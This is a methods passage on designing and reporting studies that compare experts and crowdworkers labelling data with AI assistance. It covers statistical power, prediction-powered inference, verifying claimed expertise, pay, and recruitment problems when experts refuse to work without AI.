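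If a study has too few items, recruiting more people eventually stops helping. Suppose the difference between the engineers' gain and the crowdworkers' gain varies across reports with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 25 reports, the standard error can't fall below 15 ÷ √25, or three points. Even with unlimited participants, the study would have only about a 52% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. With 100 reports, the maximum chance would be about 98%.

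No participant has to label all 100 items. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 30 people respond to 15 items each. If everyone gets the same items, the study covers only 15, but if three groups of ten each get a different set, it covers 45 with the same effort. In the crossed study, engineers and crowdworkers would have to get the same sets. Using more items also means the researchers need more reference labels, which usually come from experts too.

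### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to make expert labels go further. They developed the method for predictions from machine-learning models, but the arithmetic also works for labels from crowdworkers. Experts label a small random sample, and the researchers use it to measure how far the cheap labels are off on average. For a mean, the estimate is

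average of the cheap labels on all items − average of (cheap label − expert label) on the sample

Suppose the telephone company has 10,000 fault reports and wants to know what share describe a safety hazard. Crowdworkers label all of them and mark 30% as hazards. Engineers label a random sample of 200. In that sample, the crowdworkers marked 58 as hazards and the engineers marked 42, so the crowdworkers overstated the share by 16 ÷ 200, or 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30 − 8, or 22%.

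The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (cheap − expert) ÷ n + variance of cheap ÷ N)

where n is the number of items with both labels and N is the number with cheap labels. If the crowdworkers raised 20 false alarms in the sample and missed four hazards, the three possible estimates are:

| Labels used | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only | 30% | ±0.9 points |
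| Engineers only | 21% | ±5.6 points |
| Both | 22% | ±4.8 points |

The crowdworkers' labels alone give a very precise estimate that is probably wrong. A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), sets how much weight those labels get. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 4.1 points. Without the crowdworkers, the company would need about 380 labels from engineers to match that margin.

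*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the cheap labels and the expert ones. Here R² is about 0.49, so the company needs about half as many expert labels.

The expert sample has to be random, because if engineers labeled only the difficult reports, the study would overstate the crowdworkers' errors. If a model supplies the non-expert labels, it should not have been trained on the same expert labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this would make the margin of error look too small. Poor non-expert labels make the method less useful but still valid.

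The method corrects averages but not individual labels, so the crowdworkers' false alarms stay in the dataset. It also can't replace the 175 experts in the crossed study, because the researchers want to measure how those experts respond to the AI. It would be more useful in a later trial on real work, where engineers label thousands of reports with the assistant and a panel of experts checks a random sample.

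### Finding people who really are experts

Researchers should define expertise by experience with the kind of material being annotated. For the fault reports, they might require two years' work on mobile networks, since an engineer who designs handsets may know little about networks. A job title or a broad field isn't enough, because most of the "clinicians" in Levy and colleagues' study were medical students.

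Researchers also have to check that participants have the expertise they claim. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey of 129 people who said they could program, of whom only 33 could work out that a few lines of code would print "hello world" backwards. For the new study, the team wrote 16 multiple-choice questions and tried them on 50 confirmed programmers and 100 people who were mostly not programmers. They then tested 52 workers on the platform Clickworker who listed programming as a skill, and 42% scored lower than the weakest confirmed programmer.

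False experts shrink the measured difference between the groups. If 42% of the participants recruited as engineers are laypeople who respond to the AI as crowdworkers do, a true difference of six points will appear as 0.58 × 6, or about 3.5 points. The study would then need roughly 1,040 people instead of 350 to detect it.

Danilova and colleagues also paid 47 people who didn't claim programming skill €2 for each correct answer, to see how easily they could pass. Between 29 and 36 got each basic knowledge question right, often more slowly than programmers did. Only 12 or 13 got each of the two hardest questions right, which both involved reading code. The researchers recommended six questions, four of them with time limits of 30 or 60 seconds.

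Chatbots have made screening tests much easier to pass. Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024), in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, say this is why they use tasks with written answers, which they read themselves. In two earlier studies, they screened up to 50 Prolific members a day and accepted about 48% of roughly 1,900. In a third, they asked people to write a short function and warned that they would check for AI use. They accepted 197 of 200 entries, but 30% of people dropped out, perhaps because they couldn't do the task without AI. They checked partly by asking ChatGPT whether it recognised answers as AI-written, which is weak evidence.

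Some researchers still screen participants with multiple-choice questions. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of open-source developers, used a few of Danilova and colleagues' questions and admitted only people who answered them all correctly. This keeps out careless impostors, but not impostors who get the answers from a chatbot.

A live check is safer. The researchers could confirm each engineer's employer or professional registration, then ask them over video about an unfamiliar fault report. At ten minutes each, checking 175 engineers would take about 29 hours. The report used for screening shouldn't appear in the experiment. The crowdworkers should answer the same background questions, because a few of them may be engineers.

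### Pay, and experts who won't work without AI

Experts are hard to recruit even when the pay is good. Danilova and colleagues mention a study in which 40 of 1,600 invited computer science students took part for €100. At that rate, recruiting 175 engineers would take 7,000 invitations.

Hiring 175 experts for an hour each would cost $8,750 at $50 an hour and $26,250 at $150 an hour. If 44 experts each worked one hour with AI and one hour without, their pay would total $4,400 to $13,200 at the same rates.

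Experts and crowdworkers can't receive the same hourly rate, but a study can offer both a bonus worth the same percentage of their base pay. IBM's workers got $4.25 plus two cents for each correct label, which could add up to 37%. An engineer wouldn't be motivated by two cents a label but might be by a bonus of up to 37% of their fee.

Some experts now refuse to work without AI at any ordinary rate of pay. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this when it repeated a study of experienced software developers. In the original study, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. The new experiment began in August 2025 and paid $50 an hour instead of $150. It included 57 developers and over 800 tasks, which METR randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

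More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the results probably understate AI's benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

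In a crossed study, refusals could also create a false difference between experts and crowdworkers. Suppose AI would raise the scores of half the engineers by ten points and the other half by two, for an average of six. If 60% of the first half refuse to take part, the average gain among the remaining engineers is only 4.3 points. Crowdworkers who accept every kind of small task would show no such drop. With many of the engineers who would benefit most missing from the study, the researchers might wrongly conclude that experts benefit less from AI than crowdworkers do.

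METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. All three suit annotation, where the researchers choose the items anyway and an engineer has to work without AI for only an hour. METR is also considering assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

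Before assigning experts to work with or without AI, researchers should get everyone's agreement to do either. The analysis should include experts who later drop out. Researchers should also watch the unassisted sessions if they can, since undisclosed AI use would shrink the measured effect.

### What to report

Eckman and colleagues recommend that researchers document who labelled the data, how those people were chosen, what instructions they received and how long they spent on each item. Standard forms exist for some of this, but they are useful only if researchers fill them in properly. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of language models' proficiency in Quebec French, includes a completed form with questions about whether the evaluators were experts and whether they were paid, but its answer on statistical power has the letter X where the number should be.

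A report on a study of AI assistance with experts should cover at least the following:

- where the researchers found each group, what they paid, and how many people refused or dropped out with and without AI
- how they defined and checked expertise, with each person's years of experience and accuracy without AI
- age, sex, education and country for each group, and any other characteristic that might affect the labels
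- attitudes to AI and experience with similar tools
- whether participants could use other AI tools, how the researchers checked, and how many people they suspect of doing so
- who made the reference labels, what those people knew about the subject, how often they agreed, and whether they had seen any AI output first
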